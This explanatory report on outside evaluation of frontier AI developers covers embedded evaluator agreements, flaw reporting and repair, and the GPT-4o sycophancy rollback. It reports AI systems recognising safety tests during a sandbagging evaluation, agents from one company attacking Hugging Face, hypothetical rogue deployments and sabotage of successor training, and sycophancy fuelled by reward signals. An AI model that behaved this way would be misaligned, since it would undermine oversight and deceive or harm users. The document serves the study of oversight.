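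Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. It set up tests in which a high score appeared to risk blocking the model's release or causing developers to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a safety test, compared with none in the samples without this pressure. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave if it didn't recognise a test.

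OpenAI also wants reports to give the expected cost of each success where evaluators can measure it. For example, if an attack cost $10 an attempt and worked only 2% of the time, each success would cost $500 on average, which many criminals could afford.

These are good recommendations, and most would improve a developer's own reports too. They mainly concern how evaluators run a test, and OpenAI leaves open how to evaluate whether a model tends to misbehave. The list also omits business terms, so an evaluator could follow it fully without telling readers who paid for the work, who chose the evaluator or who approved the text. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard for this kind of work covers operating conditions.

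### Why testing the final checkpoint comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough.

The company's staff may use a model long before the public does. In that period, a misaligned model might start running copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use and what staff do when they see something worrying. Evaluators can't learn these things by testing the model alone. Models also increasingly recognise tests, as GPT-5.5 did. Records of ordinary internal use can help because they show what a model did when it wasn't being tested.

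Apollo Research's main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Apollo correctly points out that the problem arose well before the final checkpoint, so a test of that checkpoint could not have caught it. But an embedded evaluator might not have caught it either, since OpenAI's own employees had more access than any outsider and didn't prevent the attack.

Apollo Research's argument strongly supports earlier access to models and records. It does not by itself justify placing evaluators inside the company, since a developer could send many records to an evaluator's own office. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives some additional reasons: embedded evaluators can follow decisions as staff make them, speak to employees directly and notice blind spots. An outsider must already know which documents to request. Apollo was preparing to become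 an embedded evaluator when it published its argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

### METR's early tests of wider access

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, was an early attempt to assess what happens inside companies. METR assessed the four participating companies rather than individual models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically without waiting for a product launch.

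METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies in February and March 2026 could have started a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means (the harmful actions the agents are capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). A capable model may have the means but no opportunity if the company watches it closely, so the same model could pose different risks at two companies.

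METR drew on published documents, information from the companies, an embedded red-teaming exercise, and its own tests of public models and models the companies had shared. This range helped METR cover internal use and company procedures, two of the gaps Apollo Research later described. But METR depended on the companies for much of the internal evidence and needed their consent to do the work.

A smaller exercise at OpenAI tested giving outside evaluators closer access. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that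 never left the building.

The researchers had deep access but limited freedom to publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in later evaluations.

In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the problem was instead that the investigators had too little time on site to make full use of the huge archive they could access. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days at OpenAI at first, and later visits brought the total to six. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly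 worse than that of human researchers.

### From the September pledges to signed agreements

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge that day, with employee-like access for the evaluators. Neither pledge settled who the evaluators would be, who would pay them or what they could publish.

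Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations proposed some answers in an open letter. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions for credible work. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and people from METR, SecureBio and the research lab Transluce, all of which now evaluate Anthropic or OpenAI. They signed in a personal capacity. They know the work well, but some of their employers benefit from better terms.

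Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture but believes pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, but it also helps businesses adopt AI, so readers of its evaluations would need to know how much it earns from work involving Anthropic's products.

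On 22 September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is common in security research, and it protects the public if it is short and has a fixed end.

METR proposed its own terms on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones, METR said that evaluators experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. This is a useful definition of "employee-like" because even employees can't see everything, so it compares the evaluator with an employee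 doing the same job.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's leaders also encouraged staff to work with them directly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

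The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Most questions about the company's risks don't depend on customer data, but some depend on the architecture. For example, METR might want to know whether a model's written reasoning includes everything important that it works out. The answer depends partly on how the model passes information from one step to the next, and METR would have to rely on Anthropic's description of that.

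*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require narrowly defined kinds of redactions, but METR can question them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly.

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

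METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More internal information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. A trial period makes sense when an evaluator will handle dangerous information. However, Anthropic will decide whether to promote SecureBio after reading its review, which could discourage harsh criticism. Anthropic could reduce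 this problem by publishing in advance what an evaluator must do to move up a tier.

### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
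| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, and a public report on released models only |

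OpenAI and METR had also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, according to Mowshowitz.

Apollo Research's questions follow from an argument it made in October. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues to build more capable models. The claims are that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers' controls, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to do so during internal use, and that someone would have noticed if the model had reasoned about trying. Only the second is mainly about tests. The other three require records from inside the company, so an evaluator with access only to the final model could say little about them.

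Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) confirms that its six staff will investigate all four. They will see relevant code and datasets, training-run results along with the available reasoning and rewards, and checkpoints they can question. The agreement limits this access to particular claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might look bad.

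OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may speak to, although Apollo Research can suggest names. NPR reports that if any other employee approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer worried about a manager's decision may be reluctant to raise the concern on those terms.

Apollo Research also can't publish something it learned only from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, if an employee mentioned that monitoring had failed for a weekend, Apollo Research could publish this only if it found the gap in the monitoring records itself or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects readers from office rumours and protects OpenAI from having an offhand remark treated as an official statement. But it works badly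 for events that left no record, which interviews are most useful for finding.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo Research can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right it calls *meta-transparency* and considers essential to the pilot.

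Transluce described its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published three days before OpenAI's announcement. Under those terms, its staff will work with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw chains of thought. They will also review selected tests, transcripts from past training runs and safety documents. They can request more material, and will report what they requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says this isn't comparable to employee-like access.

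OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. It covers computing costs and provides equipment, but Transluce accepts no payment. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that remain internal.

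The second restriction is serious because risks from internal models were a large part of the case for embedding evaluators. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users and that OpenAI's tests had missed the deception, Transluce couldn't publish the result. It could give the result to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes over access directly to that committee. The committee has authority over the company, but the public has to trust it to act on the evidence.

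### The two programmes against the forum's conditions

The table compares the announced terms with the five conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with editorial control | METR takes no money from AI companies and publishes without approval. Anthropic pays Accenture. | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, with restrictions. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. |
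| Several organisations with different expertise | METR has employee-like access. SecureBio and Accenture are at earlier stages. | Four organisations will study different questions. |
| Openness about methods, findings and terms | METR can publicly challenge narrowly defined redactions. | Apollo Research and Transluce can explain the effect of redactions. Transluce can't publish on internal models. |
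| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for funding. | Transluce has no fee from OpenAI to lose. |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Close to it, without the models' architecture or legally privileged information. | Selected models, records and employees. |

Anthropic comes closer to the letter on access and publication. Its clearest departure is withholding the architecture, because the signatories allow exceptions to access only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. OpenAI does better on variety, because four teams with different methods are less likely to share a blind spot, though each will see only part of the company.

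The signatories accept that a company may make redactions for a limited time to protect intellectual property, security, privacy, customers' information and public safety. OpenAI's right to request the removal of "other non-public information" from Transluce's report is broader, because almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public.

The condition on retaliation covers lawsuits as well as money. An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose its access. METR, for example, would probably have much more trouble doing its work if the companies stopped inviting it. OpenAI's announcement includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods, but no internal protocol can guarantee an evaluator another invitation.

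The letter's signatories also warned that embedded evaluation should add to public transparency and wider access for independent researchers, and shouldn't replace them.

### The critics and the companies' replies

Critics of OpenAI's programme objected most to its narrow scope. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the group's October proposal.

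OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their relevance to important safety claims. A spokesperson said that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The reply about standards is true but doesn't explain much, because Anthropic also noted that there were no standards and a month later gave METR considerably more access. OpenAI's better argument is that these are pilots. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, which will test whether the limits were temporary.

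Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the final say over much of it. Companies have a legitimate reason to screen people who will see their code, because an evaluator could take trade secrets to a competitor. But a company that chooses the evaluator, its staff and its interviewees can avoid difficult findings without editing the report. Critics of Anthropic's programme compare private evaluators with accounting firms, which have had conflicts of interest with the companies they audit,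 and some think only government regulation can solve the problem. Pooled or government funding, which Anthropic supports, would address the question of who pays the evaluators. To answer the objection fully, Anthropic would also have to let somebody else choose them.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its programme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the bank. Krell said that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

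A simple calculation shows what a small team is likely to miss. Suppose evaluators read a random 5% of a company's records, and a certain problem appears in *k* of them. If the records are numerous, the chance that the evaluators see the problem at least once is about

1 − 0.95^*k*.

Evaluators have about a 92% chance of noticing a problem that appears in 50 records, but only a 5% chance if it appears in one. Small teams can therefore find common faults quite reliably, but when they find nothing, that is weak evidence that there are no rare faults, and a single rogue deployment could cause great harm. Evaluators can improve the odds by searching where trouble is likely, and employees can direct them there, so OpenAI's limits on conversations are more harmful than they might seem.

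Evaluators and companies also disagree about withheld evidence. To judge or explain a risk, an evaluator may need details that the company regards as trade secrets. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious people or competitors if it became public, and that trusted evaluators can examine it and share their reasoned conclusions instead. This is a good reason to have evaluators, but readers have to take more on trust as a company redacts more. If an evaluator uses its right to announce a redaction, readers learn only that something is missing.

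### What governments and accords require

Companies agreed to most of this voluntarily. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a legal requirement. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, except in some cases, such as when they have searched and found nobody suitable. The code doesn't require them to let evaluators work inside the company.

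The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. According to ITPro, Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, while OpenAI describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. Under either description, a company can decide how much an evaluator sees. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies the accord even though it falls short of Altman's pledge.

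California sued OpenAI in the week that the company announced its four evaluators. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over internal records, a power that none of the embedded evaluators has.

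## From an outside report to a fix

An embedded evaluator can sometimes speak directly to the people who could fix a problem, but most outside testers have to send the developer a report and wait. Several people then have to act on the report, and it can stall at any point even if nobody decides to ignore it.

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacist asks a chatbot 40 times how much of a common medicine to give a child who weighs 44 pounds. The chatbot usually converts the weight to 20 kilograms and gives the right dose, but 4 times it treats the weight as 44 kilograms and recommends more than twice that dose. The pharmacist decides to tell the developer.

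### Where to send a report

The pharmacist's first problem is that she may not find anywhere to send the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific flaws. Some companies accept reports of AI-specific flaws even when their policies don't mention them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has repaired such flaws in its AI agent, but a tester can't count on this.

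Large developers may instead have several channels for similar reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives one email address for jailbreaks and safety issues, and Anthropic's bounty rules give another. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a separate form for universal jailbreaks that involve biological threats. If the pharmacist writes to a company's security team by mistake, the team may close her report as out of scope. Unless someone forwards it, nobody who could correct the dosing will see it.

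*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases of AI failures. Three accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations. Their forms range from 7 to 53 fields.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers who receive reports and security researchers who write them. Some of the researchers tried early versions of a new form by reporting flaws they had already found. From the survey and the consultation, the paper identifies five problems:

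- Testers often don't know which channels exist, or what happens to a report after they send it.
- The rules on what a tester may report are unclear, and each organisation sorts flaws into different categories.
- Forms collect inconsistent information and often leave out details that staff need for triage.
- Organisations seldom pass reports on to others that the flaw affects.
- Few forms advise people who have found material that is illegal to possess. Only one of the 12 includes guidance on child sexual abuse material, though Google directs researchers to a separate process for illegal content.

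### Short forms and useful reports

Testers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted a simple form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. Developers need to know the model, its version, how the tester accessed it and, because local laws differ, where the tester was. Most forms ask only for the model's name. If the pharmacist used a fast mode that skips step-by-step reasoning, an engineer who tests the slower mode might never see the error. But the pharmacist may not know which mode she used, and she might give up if the form requires an answer.

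FLARE-AI, the form the paper proposes, begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. If the flaw involves abuse material, the form blocks the submission and directs the tester to the appropriate authorities. Only 6 fields are required, but a tester who knows more can fill in up to 30.

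The pharmacist would answer no to all three questions, so she could skip the questions about attackers. She could download the finished report without leaving a copy on the website, or send it to several developers, security organisations and databases at once. The recipients' software could read the report and convert it to their own formats.

This is a sensible compromise, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster repairs. Their trials with security researchers helped remove confusing questions but couldn't show how developers would respond. Most of the organisations they consulted were North American or European. Some of the paper's authors also work for organisations that would receive the reports, so they have practical knowledge but also an interest in the form's success.

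Easier reporting could also overwhelm the recipients. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* reports that the software company received over 1,390 bounty reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Elastic built an AI triage agent whose decisions match human ones 85% of the time. At that rate, its decisions would differ from a human's on about 200 of those reports, and any valid ones it rejected could be missed unless a person checked. A form that sends each report to many organisations could multiply this work, so it needs a good way to recognise duplicates.

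### Flaws that several models share

Suppose the pharmacist finds the same error in another company's chatbot. That chatbot may run on the first company's model, which the second company can't retrain. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies in this position forward reports to the model's developer or tell testers whose model they use.

The two companies may also have trained separate models that happen to share the flaw. Anthropic asks testers to send a separate report to each affected company. This informs everyone who needs to know, but the tester has to do all the work and may not know which other models to check. If she reports to only one developer, the others may never hear about the flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

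The timing of publication matters more when the flaw would help an attacker. If one company repairs its model and publishes the details, anyone can try the same attack on other companies' unrepaired models. In *coordinated disclosure*, the tester and the affected companies keep the details private during repairs and agree when to publish. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long organised this for software and has begun to handle AI flaws. Telling more companies increases the risk of a leak. A slow company can also delay publication, so the agreement should include a final date.

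### Acknowledgement and reproduction

A useful acknowledgement confirms that a person has read the report, and it includes a reference number and a date for the next update. An automatic reply shows only that the message arrived, and the report may go unread if nobody is responsible for the inbox.

Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mention AI give a timeline for responding, compared with 31% of those that don't. But these timelines may not cover every kind of flaw. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but its policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour. OpenAI encourages people to report those through other channels.

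HackerOne expects the bounty programmes it hosts to respond within 5 days and complete triage within 10. If a programme misses these deadlines, HackerOne stops new submissions until the programme has dealt with the overdue reports.

Next, staff have to reproduce the flaw. They need the exact wording of the question, the model's version and settings, the date, and the number of attempts and failures. The pharmacist's best transcript alone would show that the error can happen, but staff would not know how many times to try.

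If attempts are independent and the true failure rate is 10%, an engineer who tries five times has a 59% chance of seeing only correct answers and might close the report. The engineer would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the error. That may still be too few, because 4 failures in 40 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 24%. At 3%, the engineer would need about 100 attempts for the same chance.

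Some policies make it easy to reject flaws like this. Piao and colleagues found five companies that excluded AI flaws testers couldn't reliably reproduce. One of them, Meta, rules out flaws that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Like OpenAI's 50% rule for hijacked agents, these policies can exclude a flaw that rarely appears but affects many people.

The developer may also have updated the model since the pharmacist tested it, in which case staff need to run her question on both versions. If both give only correct answers, staff may not have run the question enough times. If only the old version fails, the update may have fixed the problem by accident, and staff should check that the improvement lasts.

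### Severity and assignment

To judge severity, staff need to know how much harm one failure could do, how often it happens, how many people it could affect and whether they would notice. The pharmacist knows how dangerous the wrong dose would be, but only the developer knows how often people ask about it. If staff read a single transcript without asking her, they may mistake a dangerous overdose for a small arithmetic error and give the report low priority.

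Academic researchers told Longpre and colleagues that a problem can look minor for one person but become serious across society. One of their examples was sycophancy, in which a model flatters or agrees with its user too readily. FLARE-AI therefore has separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society.

After rating the report, the developer has to assign it to a team. This is harder for a model's behaviour than for an ordinary software bug, which is usually in code that a particular team maintains. The dosing error could be a matter for the team that trains the model, the team that writes its instructions or the team that works on health, and each might reasonably expect another to deal with it. One named person should therefore stay responsible for the report until the developer has answered it, even if several teams contribute to the fix.

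Developers also disagree about whether a report about a model's behaviour can lead to a fix. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's argument that such issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". This is often true of the model, but a developer can change the system around it.

### Choosing a repair

A developer can change the product's configuration, a classifier, the model's training or the account enforcement policy. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

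| Repair | Speed | Reach | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product configuration, such as the system prompt or the model version | Hours or days | The product whose settings change | A new instruction can alter unrelated answers |
| Classifier | Hours to change a threshold, days or weeks to retrain | Products that use the classifier | It may block harmless answers |
| Model training | Weeks or months | Products that adopt the new model | Other behaviour may change |
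| Enforcement policy | Days, plus the time it takes to detect violations | Accounts that break the rule | Innocent users and testers may lose access |

For the dosing error, the quickest repair might be a system prompt instruction to convert every weight to kilograms and show the result before giving a dose. Parents could then spot a mistake. However, the instruction wouldn't protect people who use the same model through another company's app, because that company writes its own system prompt.

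A classifier could block dosage answers that look wrong, but it would also block some correct ones. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 dosage answers are wrong, and the classifier blocks 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It would block 90 wrong answers and 495 right ones. This might be acceptable if the chatbot sent those users to a pharmacist, but it would be a serious nuisance if the chatbot refused to help.

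Further training could reduce the error wherever the new model runs, including in apps with their own system prompts. It takes longer, and the developer has to check that the model hasn't become worse at something else. Enforcement wouldn't help because the parents have done nothing wrong, and it is more useful against people who deliberately misuse a product.

Developers can combine these repairs. A new instruction could protect parents this week while the training team works on the next version of the model. But the temporary repair may hide the flaw, and the training team may lose interest, so the developer should keep the report open until someone has tested the model without the temporary instruction.

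Some reports lead to a warning instead of a fix. Anthropic may pay $100 for a security report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. A warning can be reasonable when users control the risk, but few parents would read a chatbot's documentation before asking it about a dose.

### Retesting, replying and publishing

Staff need repeated trials after the repair for the same reason they needed them before. If the original failure rate was 10%, staff would have about an 8% chance of seeing at most one failure in 40 attempts even if the repair did nothing. After 30 correct answers in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, using a 95% confidence limit. After 300, the limit falls to about 1%.

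The retest should include the pharmacist's original question, versions of it with different weights and wordings, and questions that the chatbot already answered correctly. Varying the weight shows whether the repair works for children who don't weigh 44 pounds. Staff should record the settings and run the same test on later versions, because new training can bring the error back. Ideally, the pharmacist would also try the repaired chatbot, since she may notice a new mistake that the developer's staff miss.

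The developer then needs to tell the tester what it found, what it changed and what problems remain. If she hears only that the report is closed, she can't tell whether the developer fixed the error, rejected the report or confused it with a different one. HackerOne advises companies to explain a delay before they miss a deadline.

Publication lets other companies and users learn from the report. The pharmacist and the developer need to agree on the date, the technical details and who receives credit. Under the default setting in HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, either side can ask to publish a closed report, and a resolved report becomes public within 30 days if neither objects. Different rules apply to reports closed as duplicates or as not applicable, so how staff close a report can affect whether anyone else sees it. In 2024, OpenAI's bounty rules set a target of authorising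 publication within 90 days of receiving a report.

OpenAI also publishes some confirmed security flaws with CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for software vulnerabilities. It generally assigns these to flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its own servers, and it excludes model behaviour. A dosing error in ChatGPT would therefore get no CVE number. The pharmacist could submit the error to a public database of AI incidents, but that would not oblige the developer to respond.

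### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer may not act on a warning, even when its own staff raise it before release. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

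OpenAI had trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its answers. The update combined changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

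Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's personality and of abilities such as maths and coding, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

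OpenAI's own expert testers also spent time talking to the model. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were enough to stop a launch when the other results looked good. It launched the model because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

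The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use, internal signals and feedback from users, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt as partial protection against the harm until they could restore the previous version. They began restoring it on Monday, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

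OpenAI doesn't say how much of the evidence that weekend came from users' complaints. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company thanked everyone who had spoken up and admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin" but welcomed the second account, which he compared to a good review of a service outage.

User feedback had different effects at different stages. As a training signal, it probably made the problem worse, and during the A/B test it contributed to OpenAI's decision to launch. After the launch, it helped reveal the mistake. In a written complaint, users can also explain what went wrong, which they can't do with a thumbs-down.

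OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could then block a release even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It would announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

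The expert testers had early access to the right model and gave their warning in time. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention any further test to find out what had bothered them. Staff could, for example, have given the old and new versions the same bad business plans and checked whether the new one praised them more. This might have turned a vague impression into evidence that OpenAI could weigh against the A/B results.

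The warning's importance is clear in hindsight, but OpenAI didn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. Letting any uneasy tester block a launch could make it very hard to release anything. A less restrictive rule would require a named person to investigate the concern, record what they found and explain any decision to launch anyway. OpenAI's new approval step could work this way, but the company didn't say who would give the approval or whether they would have to answer individual warnings.

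### How outsiders could judge the process

Developers could publish four measures to show how well they handle reports.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | Median time from submission until a person who has read the report replies | Automatic replies can make it look short |
| Time to fix | Median time from submission until a repair passes its retest, counting unfixed reports | An average of closed reports leaves out the ones still waiting |
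| Share of fixes retested | Fixes checked with enough repeated trials, divided by all fixes | A single successful trial may count as a retest |
| Rate of recurrence | Repaired flaws that return within a year, divided by those the developer kept testing | Too few trials can miss a flaw that has returned |

Suppose a developer receives ten valid reports, fixes six in five days each and leaves four open for a year. If it counts only the closed reports, its average time to fix is five days, even though 40% of the flaws remain. The developer should therefore publish the number and age of open reports alongside this average. It should also report serious and minor flaws separately, because quick fixes to minor flaws could otherwise hide long delays on serious ones.

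Anthropic has been working on a broad repair to the permission screen in Claude Code, its coding agent. Until that repair is finished, it may close new reports as duplicates if it expects the repair to fix the flaws they describe. This avoids repeated work, but Anthropic can close a report long before it fixes the flaw, so the time it takes to close reports is a poor measure of how quickly it fixes flaws.

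Companies already publish some of this information for security bounties. HackerOne's *Program Metrics* lists the average times to first response, triage, closure and payment among the figures a company can choose to display on its programme's page. HackerOne calculates these averages over three months. Anthropic's security bounty runs on HackerOne but excludes model behaviour, so even a full set of figures would not cover reports like the pharmacist's.

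OpenAI's pages on Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, have also shown some figures on response times and rewards. When OpenAI launched its security bounty, Fortune (2023) reported that staff accepted or rejected reports in about two hours on average. That average measured triage in the programme's first days, when it had identified only 14 vulnerabilities. Days after the safety bounty opened in 2026, DIGIT reported two rewarded flaws and an average payment of $500. The reward figures give little idea of how quickly OpenAI fixed the flaws.

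Anthropic is more open about flaws it finds in other people's software than about flaws outsiders find in its own systems. Its public dashboard on using Claude to search for vulnerabilities in open-source programs includes how many possible flaws Claude found and what share outside reviewers confirmed. Anthropic aims to share details of the most serious vulnerabilities after 30 days and of others after 45, though releasing a patch can change the date. It sets no comparable deadline for publishing the flaws outsiders find in its own systems. Repairing a model may take longer than repairing a program, but Anthropic could still publish how many reports it has received and how long they have been open.

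Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish what share of its fixes it retests or how often repaired flaws return. These figures would be especially useful for model behaviour, where one correct answer is weak evidence of a fix and new training can undo a repair. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track safety problems and share data with outside researchers. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the public AI incidents they studied, yet only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems under their disclosure policies. Figures that cover only security flaws would therefore leave out many publicly known failures.

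## Keeping external tests contained

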